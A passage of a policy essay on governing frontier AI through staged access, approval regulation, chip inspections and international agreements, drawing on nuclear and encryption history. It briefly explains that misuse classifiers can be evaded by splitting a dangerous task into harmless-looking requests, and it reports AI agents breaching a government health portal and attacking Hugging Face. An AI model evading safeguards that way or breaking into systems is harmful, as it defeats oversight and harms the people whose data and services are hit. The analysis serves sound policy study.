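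The argument about cost is weak for AI, because private investors already pay for most of the work. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company can also spend its revenue on a more capable model instead of better containment, which would increase the danger without bringing the end of Phase 2 closer. A regulator could reduce this problem by taxing sales to fund containment research, much like the tax Forrest suggested for inspections.

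### The case for a moratorium

In CRPG's *Regulatory Timeline, Phase 2* (2006), a post for an Indonesian research centre, the legal scholar Mohamad Mova Al Afghani proposed banning commercial use of the assembler and reserving it for research until Phase 2 was over. He wanted the ban mainly because he expected commercial use to halt international trade and put people out of work. He thought markets might crash even if nobody released the technology. A moratorium would give governments time to educate the public and design laws for the new economy. Meanwhile, an international body would hold the first assembler in trust.

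Al Afghani accepted that this body might leak secrets or become corrupt. If it became corrupt, he would end the restrictions and give the technology to everyone immediately, because he feared world domination more than a recession. He called this position preliminary. It is the weakest part of his plan, because nobody can contain an assembler in Phase 2, and releasing the technology then would give assemblers to the people Forrest wanted to keep them from.

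A better argument for a moratorium is that commercial use is hard to reverse. Customers who rely on a product will resist tighter rules, as Collingridge warned, and every new site that makes or runs it is another place where the technology could be stolen. But under a moratorium patients would wait longer for treatments, and some developers might move abroad or hide their work. A moratorium makes most sense for products that put the dangerous machine in customers' hands, and much less for ordinary goods made with it.

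### Sorting products by what they contain

Forrest's review system relies on this distinction. An agency that understands assemblers would sort products by their contents, and developers could challenge its decisions. The AI column below is a rough comparison and not part of his scheme.

| What the product contains | Example | Review in Phase 2 | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assembler | A pocket supercomputer | Existing agencies review it as they would any other product | A drug that a model helped to design |
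| An assembler that cannot copy itself | A machine that makes only food | Thorough review by experts in assemblers | A model that can do only one narrow task |
| An assembler that can copy itself | A general manufacturing device | The strictest review, and probably no sale before Phase 3 | A general model with published weights |
| A machine that could evolve | None existed | Special concern, because its abilities could change after the review | A system that keeps training itself after release |

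Sorting products by their contents means reviewers don't have to predict every possible use, and it lets harmless goods through quickly. However, a product without an assembler can still be dangerous, so the existing agencies would need enough expertise to recognise a new kind of weapon.

The second category is much harder to create in AI. Forrest's food machine would be physically unable to make anything but food. A company that sells a cooking assistant usually builds it on a general model and adds instructions to stay on the subject, but a determined user may get around those instructions. A regulator should therefore treat the assistant as a general model unless the developer can show that the restriction withstands deliberate attempts to bypass it.

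### A factory run as a public utility

Forrest expected the most valuable products to come from replicating assemblers, but he did not want customers to have these machines. Under his scheme, a small number of guarded factories would make approved designs for everybody else, and internal controls would ensure that only authorised products left.

Such a factory could make most things more cheaply than existing industry, so an unregulated owner would have an instant monopoly on almost every product. Forrest would therefore regulate the factories as public utilities. Individuals and companies would have a right to apply for access, with fair procedures for deciding who got it.

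Users would pay the cost of production, including the safety review. A design that followed an approved standard would be cheaper and quicker to review, which would give inventors a reason to use safe components. Non-profit organisations, venture capitalists and others could sponsor good designs from people who could not afford the fees.

Forrest was less sure how to rank the products in the queue. Economists could compare them by their expected benefits, but would struggle to weigh a profitable gadget against a device that saves lives. He thought the factory could at least keep the queue short by making one limited assembler that produced as many copies of a product as the customer wanted, rather than making a million copies itself.

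This would save time but weaken security somewhat. A limited assembler contains working parts of the guarded technology, and a thief could take it apart to see how it works. Customers who need only a few thousand items should probably receive the finished goods instead. The factory's owner would also see every customer's designs, so the regulator should either forbid the owner to sell competing products or require strict confidentiality.

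Forrest left open whether the factories should make a profit. He did not think their efficiency mattered much, since they would all close in Phase 4. But if the active shield took decades, the public would depend on a few slow, expensive suppliers for all that time.

### Hosted models and published weights

A company that hosts an AI model runs something like Forrest's factory. Customers send requests and receive answers, but the model and its weights stay on guarded computers. The company can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. It loses all of these powers once it publishes the weights.

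Hosting provides weaker protection than the factory would. Forrest's reviewers could spend weeks on a design before the factory made anything, but a hosted model produces answers in seconds, so most of the review has to be automatic. Developers use *classifiers*, programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. An attacker may get past them by splitting a dangerous task into requests that each look harmless. A competitor can also copy some of the model's abilities without stealing it, by training its own model on the answers.

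Access to these models is also less fair than Forrest wanted. The company that owns a model usually decides who can use it, what they pay and whether they can appeal.

### Early attempts at staged release

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published only the smallest of four versions in February, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. A few universities studied the larger versions in the meantime. By November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, and it published a detector for text written by the model.

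The nine months gave researchers time to study GPT-2, but OpenAI could not reverse any stage because it was publishing the weights. Two researchers at Brown University released their own full-size copy in August, three months before OpenAI released the original. The delay worked mainly because GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous.

Holding back a hosted model is easier to reverse, but it can still be pointless if competitors release theirs. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 and kept testing it instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei had wanted to avoid starting a race, but one began anyway. His decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, though he still suspected it was right. A regulator could have made both companies wait, which is the main advantage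 of a legal rule over one company's restraint.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The largest experiment with restricted access began on 7 April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model, because it feared a wider release would lead to large-scale cyberattacks. Under the scheme, called Project Glasswing, the companies were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's hacking skills came from general training in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from training specifically for security work.

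The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others built or maintained critical software, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations for the security of open-source software, which anyone can use and change for free and which volunteers often maintain.

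In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and have software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

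Early results were impressive for organisations that could fix their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the project's first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Some of the difference may come from a more thorough search, but the fixes still made Firefox safer.

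Progress on open-source software was much slower. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects and reported these figures on 22 May:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw it considered serious | 6,202 |
| People checked the report | 1,752 |
| The checkers confirmed a serious flaw | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the people who maintain the software | 530 |
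| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

Anthropic sent some reports unchecked because maintainers asked it to, so the stages do not follow each other exactly. It said that maintainers had received most of the reports recently and that it had probably missed some fixes. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

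The results still looked poor after almost five months. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings. Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard, still only 1.6% of the findings. Claude also seems to exaggerate how severe the flaws are. Among those whose ratings Garrity could compare, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

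In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic has good reason to keep the details of unfixed flaws secret, but that does not explain why the totals disagree. An independent organisation could check the full records and publish reliable totals.

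Anthropic's figures suggest that labour is now the main constraint on fixing flaws. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. A regulator that wants to give defenders a useful head start should therefore pay people to check and repair software. Admitting more partners would mostly produce more reports, which overworked volunteers could not handle.

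### Different safeguards for different customers

Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In June it introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as a pair with different safeguards. A company can use such a pair to sell a restricted version widely while keeping a less restricted one for customers it has checked.

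The safeguards matter a great deal in this arrangement. Anthropic warned in its system card for the two models that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A week earlier, the company had said that it had not developed safeguards strong enough to make Mythos-level abilities available to everyone, and that, to its knowledge, no competitor had either.

The US government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the directive did not end the series. Officials could attempt such a suspension only because Anthropic hosted the models.

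OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity and restricted particular features of it. On 3 September it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations, and it planned to add paying ChatGPT users and other business customers within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

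This approach gives most customers the model's other benefits without waiting for a solution to its most dangerous use. But a customer with access to the model's full abilities could misuse them or lose control of their account, so OpenAI has to check what approved customers do as well as who they are. A regulator could require such programmes to publish how many flaws their members find and fix, so that outsiders can judge whether defenders benefit enough to justify the risk.

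### What Anthropic has put on hold

Anthropic announced another restriction in November. Amodei wrote that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not good enough for more capable models. Some launches had been delayed as a result.

Press coverage confused this hold on releases with the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described six weeks as the delay to the public release. The hold has no announced end date and lasts until the classifiers improve. It applies only to new models, so customers can still buy the existing ones.

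Linking a release to a working protection makes more sense than choosing an arbitrary date. But Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough, and it has a strong commercial reason to decide soon. Tech Trenches objected that the company also judges its own progress on the training delay. Anthropic could answer this criticism by publishing the required standard in advance and letting METR's embedded researchers confirm that the classifiers meet it.

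### Approving models like medicines

A regulator, rather than the company, could decide whether an AI model is released, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines *approval regulation* as required testing combined with a power to refuse the next step. A drug company tests a new medicine on animals and then on people, then sends the results to the regulator, which decides whether the company can sell the medicine.

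A regulator's power to refuse a product makes the tests matter. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz noted that major AI companies already test models before release and bring in outsiders to help, but doubted that these tests had any consequences. A regulator with the power to refuse can also insist on better experiments. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies behave well partly because they will soon need approval for their next product. The same should be true of AI companies, which release new models every few months.

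But the FDA relies on conditions that AI meets only partly:

| What the regulator needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | The company tests and sells the same molecule | Developers and customers can retrain a model or add tools |
| Known developers | Drug companies register their work | There are few now, but cheaper training could add many |
| Tests for the main risks | Doctors have studied harms such as liver damage for decades | Researchers have no established indicators of catastrophe |
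| A view of the testing | Companies register trials, and hospitals take part | Developers do much of their testing privately |
| A way to stop illegal sales | Doctors and insurers rarely deal in unapproved drugs | Cloud companies may notice a large training run but miss a small modification |

The analogy is strongest for large developers that host their own models. They are easy to find, and they can admit customers gradually, much as a drug company moves from small trials to large ones. The analogy is much weaker for models with published weights, because a customer can modify an approved model into one the regulator has never tested.

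Open-ended use is a more basic problem. A medicine has a stated purpose, and its effects on the body are limited even when doctors prescribe it for other illnesses. A general model can write a school timetable, then look for flaws in a bank's software. Testers cannot try every possible use, and they tend to look for dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

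Carpenter and Ezell also point out that an unapproved drug can usually sit on a shelf without hurting anybody. But an unreleased AI model can be stolen or cause harm during a test, so approval would have to cover some training and internal use as well as sale.

Even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish follow-up studies. Companies promised 85 such studies of drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. An AI developer that already has millions of customers would have similar reasons to delay. An AI regulator could make approval expire unless the company completes its follow-up studies on time.

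These problems are a reason to approve a specific arrangement instead of declaring a model safe in general. The approval would cover the model, its safeguards, the tools it can use and the customers who can use it. A significant change to any of these would require another review. The developer would make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the arrangement is acceptably safe.

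Even this would require better tests. Drug regulators often use *surrogate endpoints*, measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. They may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. AI testers similarly use questions about biology to estimate the risk of a weapon. Drug researchers can eventually compare the surrogate with patients' survival, but nobody can safely check how often a dangerous model leads to a catastrophe.

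Carpenter and Ezell conclude that these conditions may not exist yet but could develop. When American drug regulation began in 1906, regulators could not block new medicines. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI regulators could learn in the same way from reporting rules and voluntary tests, though Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe might come before they have learnt enough. Giving regulators a limited power to refuse approval now would therefore be safer than waiting for a complete system.

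### Who gets left out

Restricting access can harm the people it is meant to protect. By June about 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, the project would have reached about 0.1%. Anthropic also expected many competitors to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so attackers could get these tools before the excluded defenders did.

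The best reply is that a few organisations can protect many users. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who updates the browser benefits. But repairs to shared software do not fix a hospital's own badly designed network. Wider access for specific tasks would help more there. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already removes some safeguards for approved security professionals using its public models, and the company plans to extend it to Mythos-level abilities.

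Screening will still reject many honest people. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them want to attack somebody. A check that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants would reject 90 attackers and 4,995 honest people. About 98% of those rejected would be honest, and ten attackers would still get in. Independent researchers and people in poorer countries would probably be wrongly rejected most often, because they may not have a well-known employer to vouch for them. Rejected applicants should therefore get a reason and a quick appeal, and perhaps supervised access while they wait.

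A few companies could also end up controlling access to a tool that everybody needs. Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic before they became founding partners in Glasswing. They were clearly qualified, since many organisations depend on their software and data centres, but Anthropic chose them itself. Under Forrest's utility model, an outside body would set the admission rules and hear appeals. It could reserve places for small organisations and prevent a developer from excluding its competitors.

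Approval rules can strengthen the same companies, partly because of the cost of compliance. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works better when there are only a few firms to watch, so a regulator may also find it convenient to let small competitors disappear. Setting fees by company size and providing public testing facilities would help small developers without exempting dangerous models. Forrest's sponsors could also pay for the review of a promising product whose inventor cannot afford it.

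## Extending the controls across borders

A country can enforce its Phase 2 rules only on people its courts and inspectors can reach, but the danger can cross borders. In 2026, for example, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Strict rules in one country also lose much of their value once a laboratory abroad has the same capability, or once somebody publishes the weights for anyone to copy.

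### How long a national lead lasts

Open-weight models give a rough idea of how much time a country has. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score. By that measure, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January 2026. The gap in scores was about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, so the lag is also a rough guide to how far China is behind the United States.

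If a dangerous capability followed this average, American regulators would have four months before anybody could download a comparable model. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If a breakthrough came on the day of passage, the open version would have been available for 14 months by then.

However, the lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Public tests may also understate the lag, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, which compared them with private tests. If that applied to Epoch AI's average, the average lag would be nearly eight months.

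The figure also leaves out models that companies have finished but not released, such as the three Anthropic had in the autumn, so the true frontier is further ahead. It covers a period when the leading companies kept selling their models, which let competitors study the answers and train on them. If the leaders stopped releasing models, competitors might fall further behind. If somebody stole the weights, the lag would disappear immediately. Four months is therefore a reasonable planning assumption for general ability, but a poor forecast for any particular danger.

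### Nuclear energy, phase by phase

Governments have been trying to control nuclear energy across borders for about eighty years. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and physicists soon realised that this might start a chain reaction. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues abroad to keep their results secret so that Germany could not use them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published that spring. Szilard and his colleagues then published too, because withholding their results would no longer keep the information from Germany.

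Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had begun. American journals sent papers on fission to a committee led by the physicist Gregory Breit, which asked authors to delay publication. The discoverers of plutonium withheld their paper until 1946. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

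The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, which ended Phase 1. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission a monopoly on fissile material and the plants that made it. The act also barred the government from sharing nuclear knowledge with other countries, even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. That year the United States offered to give up its weapons once an international body could prevent everyone else from making them. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the talks failed.

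The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet Union, helped by spies in the American project, tested one in August 1949. Britain followed in 1952. By then the secrecy was mostly holding back American companies that wanted to build nuclear power stations.

President Eisenhower changed the policy in December 1953, when he offered in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to share civil nuclear technology under international supervision. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed cooperation with other countries. It also let private companies own reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to promote civil nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted it to weapons.

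The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of all their nuclear material. In return they got access to civil technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel did not. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

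| Phase | Controls on nuclear energy | What ended the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (to 1945) | Voluntary secrecy, then wartime secrecy | The first bomb |
| 2 (1945 to 1954) | Government monopoly and no sharing | Rival bombs and demand for civil power |
| 3 (since 1954) | Licences at home, inspections abroad | Nothing so far |
| 4 | Not reached | |

By the end of Phase 2, engineers had learned to run reactors behind shielding and guards. But the government loosened its rules mainly because the monopoly had failed abroad and was expensive at home, which is not how Forrest later recommended ending the phase. An AI regulator could face the same pressure long before anybody can contain a model.

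No country has developed defences that can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack or a nuclear bomb hidden in a lorry. Governments have relied on deterrence instead, which requires them to know who attacked and does little to prevent an accident. Enrichment plants therefore still have guards, licences and inspectors. The public has benefited from nuclear power, which supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, but only under permanent controls.

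Those controls have kept the most dangerous steps, enrichment and reprocessing, to a few countries. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Either can supply material for a bomb. In a chapter of *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016), James Acton counted 71 countries, plus Taiwan, with significant nuclear activities, but only 15 that operated enrichment or reprocessing plants. The closest AI equivalent is to let other countries use hosted models while keeping the weights and training methods at home.

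### What sharing cost

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. The deal relied on India's promise, because the IAEA did not yet exist. India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel and in May 1974 used it in a nuclear explosion that it described as peaceful.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to make buyers accept inspections and to be especially careful about selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment. These rules made further diversion harder, but India kept its knowledge and plutonium. Many developing countries also resented the new restrictions, because they had joined the treaty partly to get the technology.

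After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly checking the material it had declared. In 1997 the agency drew up an extra agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared work, but each country chooses whether to sign it. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres could similarly miss undeclared ones.

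A country can also spread a technology by licensing it at home. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. The plant's success might have encouraged other countries to copy the method, and its small size might have made copies easier to hide. Acton found that the commission considered these questions somebody else's responsibility and that the rest of the government ignored them. The company itself made the only assessment by people who knew the process in detail, and it was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. An AI regulator should therefore have an explicit duty to consider how its approvals affect other countries.

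### How the agency sets its inspection timetable

The IAEA plans its inspections partly around the *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of material with which a country might be able to make a bomb. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics consider these thresholds too high, because even a beginner could design a bomb that needs less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

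The *conversion time* is how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming it had already prepared everything else. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these estimates, along with its goals for detecting a diversion:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
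| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

If inspectors want to raise the alarm before a country has finished, their timetable has to satisfy this condition:

time between inspections + time to analyse the results < conversion time

The goal for metal fails this test, because a country could finish the parts within ten days and the inspectors might not return for a month. The goals are a compromise, limited by cost and by what governments will accept. Cameras and tamper-evident seals cover some of the time between inspections.

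Large plants are harder to check because measurements are never exact. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%. An annual check could miss 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A monthly check would cover about 670 kg and could miss 6.7 kg, just under one significant quantity. Even then, a government could take a few kilograms each month and hide the loss in the measurement error.

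Negotiators can also lengthen the time a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran raised that time from two or three months to about a year by limiting Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks. This gave other governments longer to respond, which matters because the IAEA can report a violation but cannot stop one.

### What inspectors could count in AI

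Model weights would be a poor equivalent of plutonium because they are easy to carry and a thief can copy them without removing the original. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

AI chips are a better candidate, because they are physical and few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

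The equivalent of conversion time would be the time needed to finish a forbidden training run:

training time = forbidden compute ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^24 operations or more, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is realistic for Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
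|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days |

The significant quantity would be about 1,000 chips with monthly inspections and about 80 with annual ones, so inspectors visiting annually would have to account for much smaller groups of chips. A site with 10,000 chips would need continuous monitoring.

These figures would soon be out of date. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, and the IAEA has used 8 kg as its significant quantity for decades. But if training became three times as efficient in a year, 1,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten days. If it became 60 times as efficient, the same chips would need half a day. An AI agency would have to revise its significant quantity every year, and each revision would bring smaller sites under inspection. The calculation also leaves out running a finished model, which takes only a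 handful of chips.

### How encryption escaped its controls

The United States was much less successful at controlling encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages secret. For decades it treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. This was practical while encryption mostly meant machines for armies and embassies. But in the 1970s, academics published methods that any competent programmer could use.

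Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated him for three years before dropping the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters printed the program's code in a book and sent it overseas, where volunteers scanned it back into a computer.

Companies added to the pressure to loosen the rules. They needed encryption for online payments but could generally export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days by trying values on his institute's computers. American companies complained that foreign competitors could sell better products. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code was a form of speech, and in 2000 the government dropped most of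 the restrictions.

The rules caused harm even after they ended, because many websites kept supporting the weak keys for compatibility. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

Published weights resemble PGP, because a government cannot recall them and anybody can pass them on. Chips are more like uranium, because a frontier developer needs thousands of them and cannot download them. A regulator can therefore hope to control training for as long as it requires a lot of hardware, but should not expect an export rule to contain a model that is already public. Commercial demand will weaken both kinds of control, and the companies that want to sell chips and models abroad are far richer than the software firms of the 1990s.

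### Two proposed agreements

Scher and colleagues (2025) drafted a strict agreement for MIRI, Barnett's institute, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs free of controls. Member countries would also restrict research that helps people get around the limits, and could use sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to join.

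The upper limit is far below current practice. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 21 times the limit, and that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2026, took nearly six times the limit. The low limit leaves some room for more efficient training, but most leading AI companies would have to stop training new general models.

Inspectors would begin with continuing physical access to the chips. Barnett described some difficulties with this approach. Governments might refuse to open military data centres, or might stockpile chips before the agreement began. If nobody trusted the monitoring, countries could switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it, but they would then also lose the use of their existing models. Inspectors would also have to interview researchers about their work, but the interviews would reveal little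 if AI systems were doing the research.

Belfield's plan would build up more gradually and would let frontier training continue. It has four parts:

- **National rules.** Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run. Regulators could later require a risk assessment, and eventually their approval.
- **An international AI agency.** National testing institutes would run joint tests and agree standards. The agency would then check whether countries were following them and try out inspections of data centres.
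- **A chip agreement.** Each advanced chip would have an identity number and a record of its owners, and auditors would make random checks. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the chips.
- **A joint project.** The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training together in secure facilities. They would seek agreements with adversaries last.

The chip agreement copies the exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty by offering access to hardware in return for accepting inspection. In one of the checks Belfield describes, auditors would send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late response might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was calculating, so a company could keep its secrets.

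This plan is easier to start than the MIRI draft because each step is useful even if the next never happens. But Belfield expects the whole plan to take years or decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force almost 25 years after the first bomb, and AI regulators are unlikely to have that long. The reward also works only on countries that need imported chips. A country that expects to be excluded has a strong reason to build its own chip factories, and leaving agreements with adversaries until last would give China more reason to do so.

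### Chip controls and the talks with China

The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. These restrictions don't need anybody else's agreement, but unlike Belfield's plan, they offer China nothing in return. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies using American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China objected and threatened countermeasures.

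HeadTopics also reported that President Trump suggested Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China after two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them. This would preserve an American lead while earning money from older products. But enough older chips can still train a dangerous model, especially as training gets more efficient, and a chip already in China is hard to inspect.

The US and Chinese governments started a separate dialogue in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, in which the governments promise talks on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The statements use different names because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the countries to share good practice in testing models before release,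 according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The incident channel is the most practical part. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to alert each other. One likely case is an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A quick explanation could keep the victim's government from treating such an accident as an act of war.

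But the channel could easily fail when it is needed. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel also depends on honesty. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack to identify its own agents as the likely cause, and a government might take longer to admit that a military system was responsible.

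The Shenzhen meeting produced few details. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) was more modest and said Xi had called for better communication and coordination. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Trump told the wider summit the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

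The proposals and existing measures differ most in what an outsider could check:

| Measure | What outsiders could verify | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Whether declared chips are doing forbidden training | Hidden chips, secret research and copied weights |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Who owns registered chips, and whether data centre records match their use | Chips made outside the scheme, and efficient training on fewer chips |
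| US export controls | Licensed sales and deliveries | Smuggled chips and what buyers do with legal ones |
| US-China dialogue | Very little beyond what each side reports | Anything a government hides or has not noticed |

### The race argument

The usual objection to national rules is that a country which slows down alone will lose its lead to a rival. Suppose American developers are four months ahead and pause for six. If Chinese developers keep going at the same speed, they will be two months ahead when the pause ends, and the dangerous capability will still be developed.

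Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examined a stronger version of this argument, which says governments should drop safety rules to win the race. He identified and rejected three assumptions behind it: that a lead will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

The lead does look short. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A country that gives up its safety rules for a lead of a few months gains little lasting advantage. But the figures also weaken the case for one country stopping alone, because a close rival will soon develop dangerous systems anyway.

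Abiri's evidence on innovation is less convincing for the strictest controls. Much of it comes from research on environmental rules, under which companies could often redesign their products and sometimes improved them. Companies can similarly absorb the cost of reporting and testing, but they cannot comply with a ban on training by redesigning a product.

His strongest point is about security. Being first helps a country only if it can control what it has built, and a rival can steal a poorly guarded model within days.

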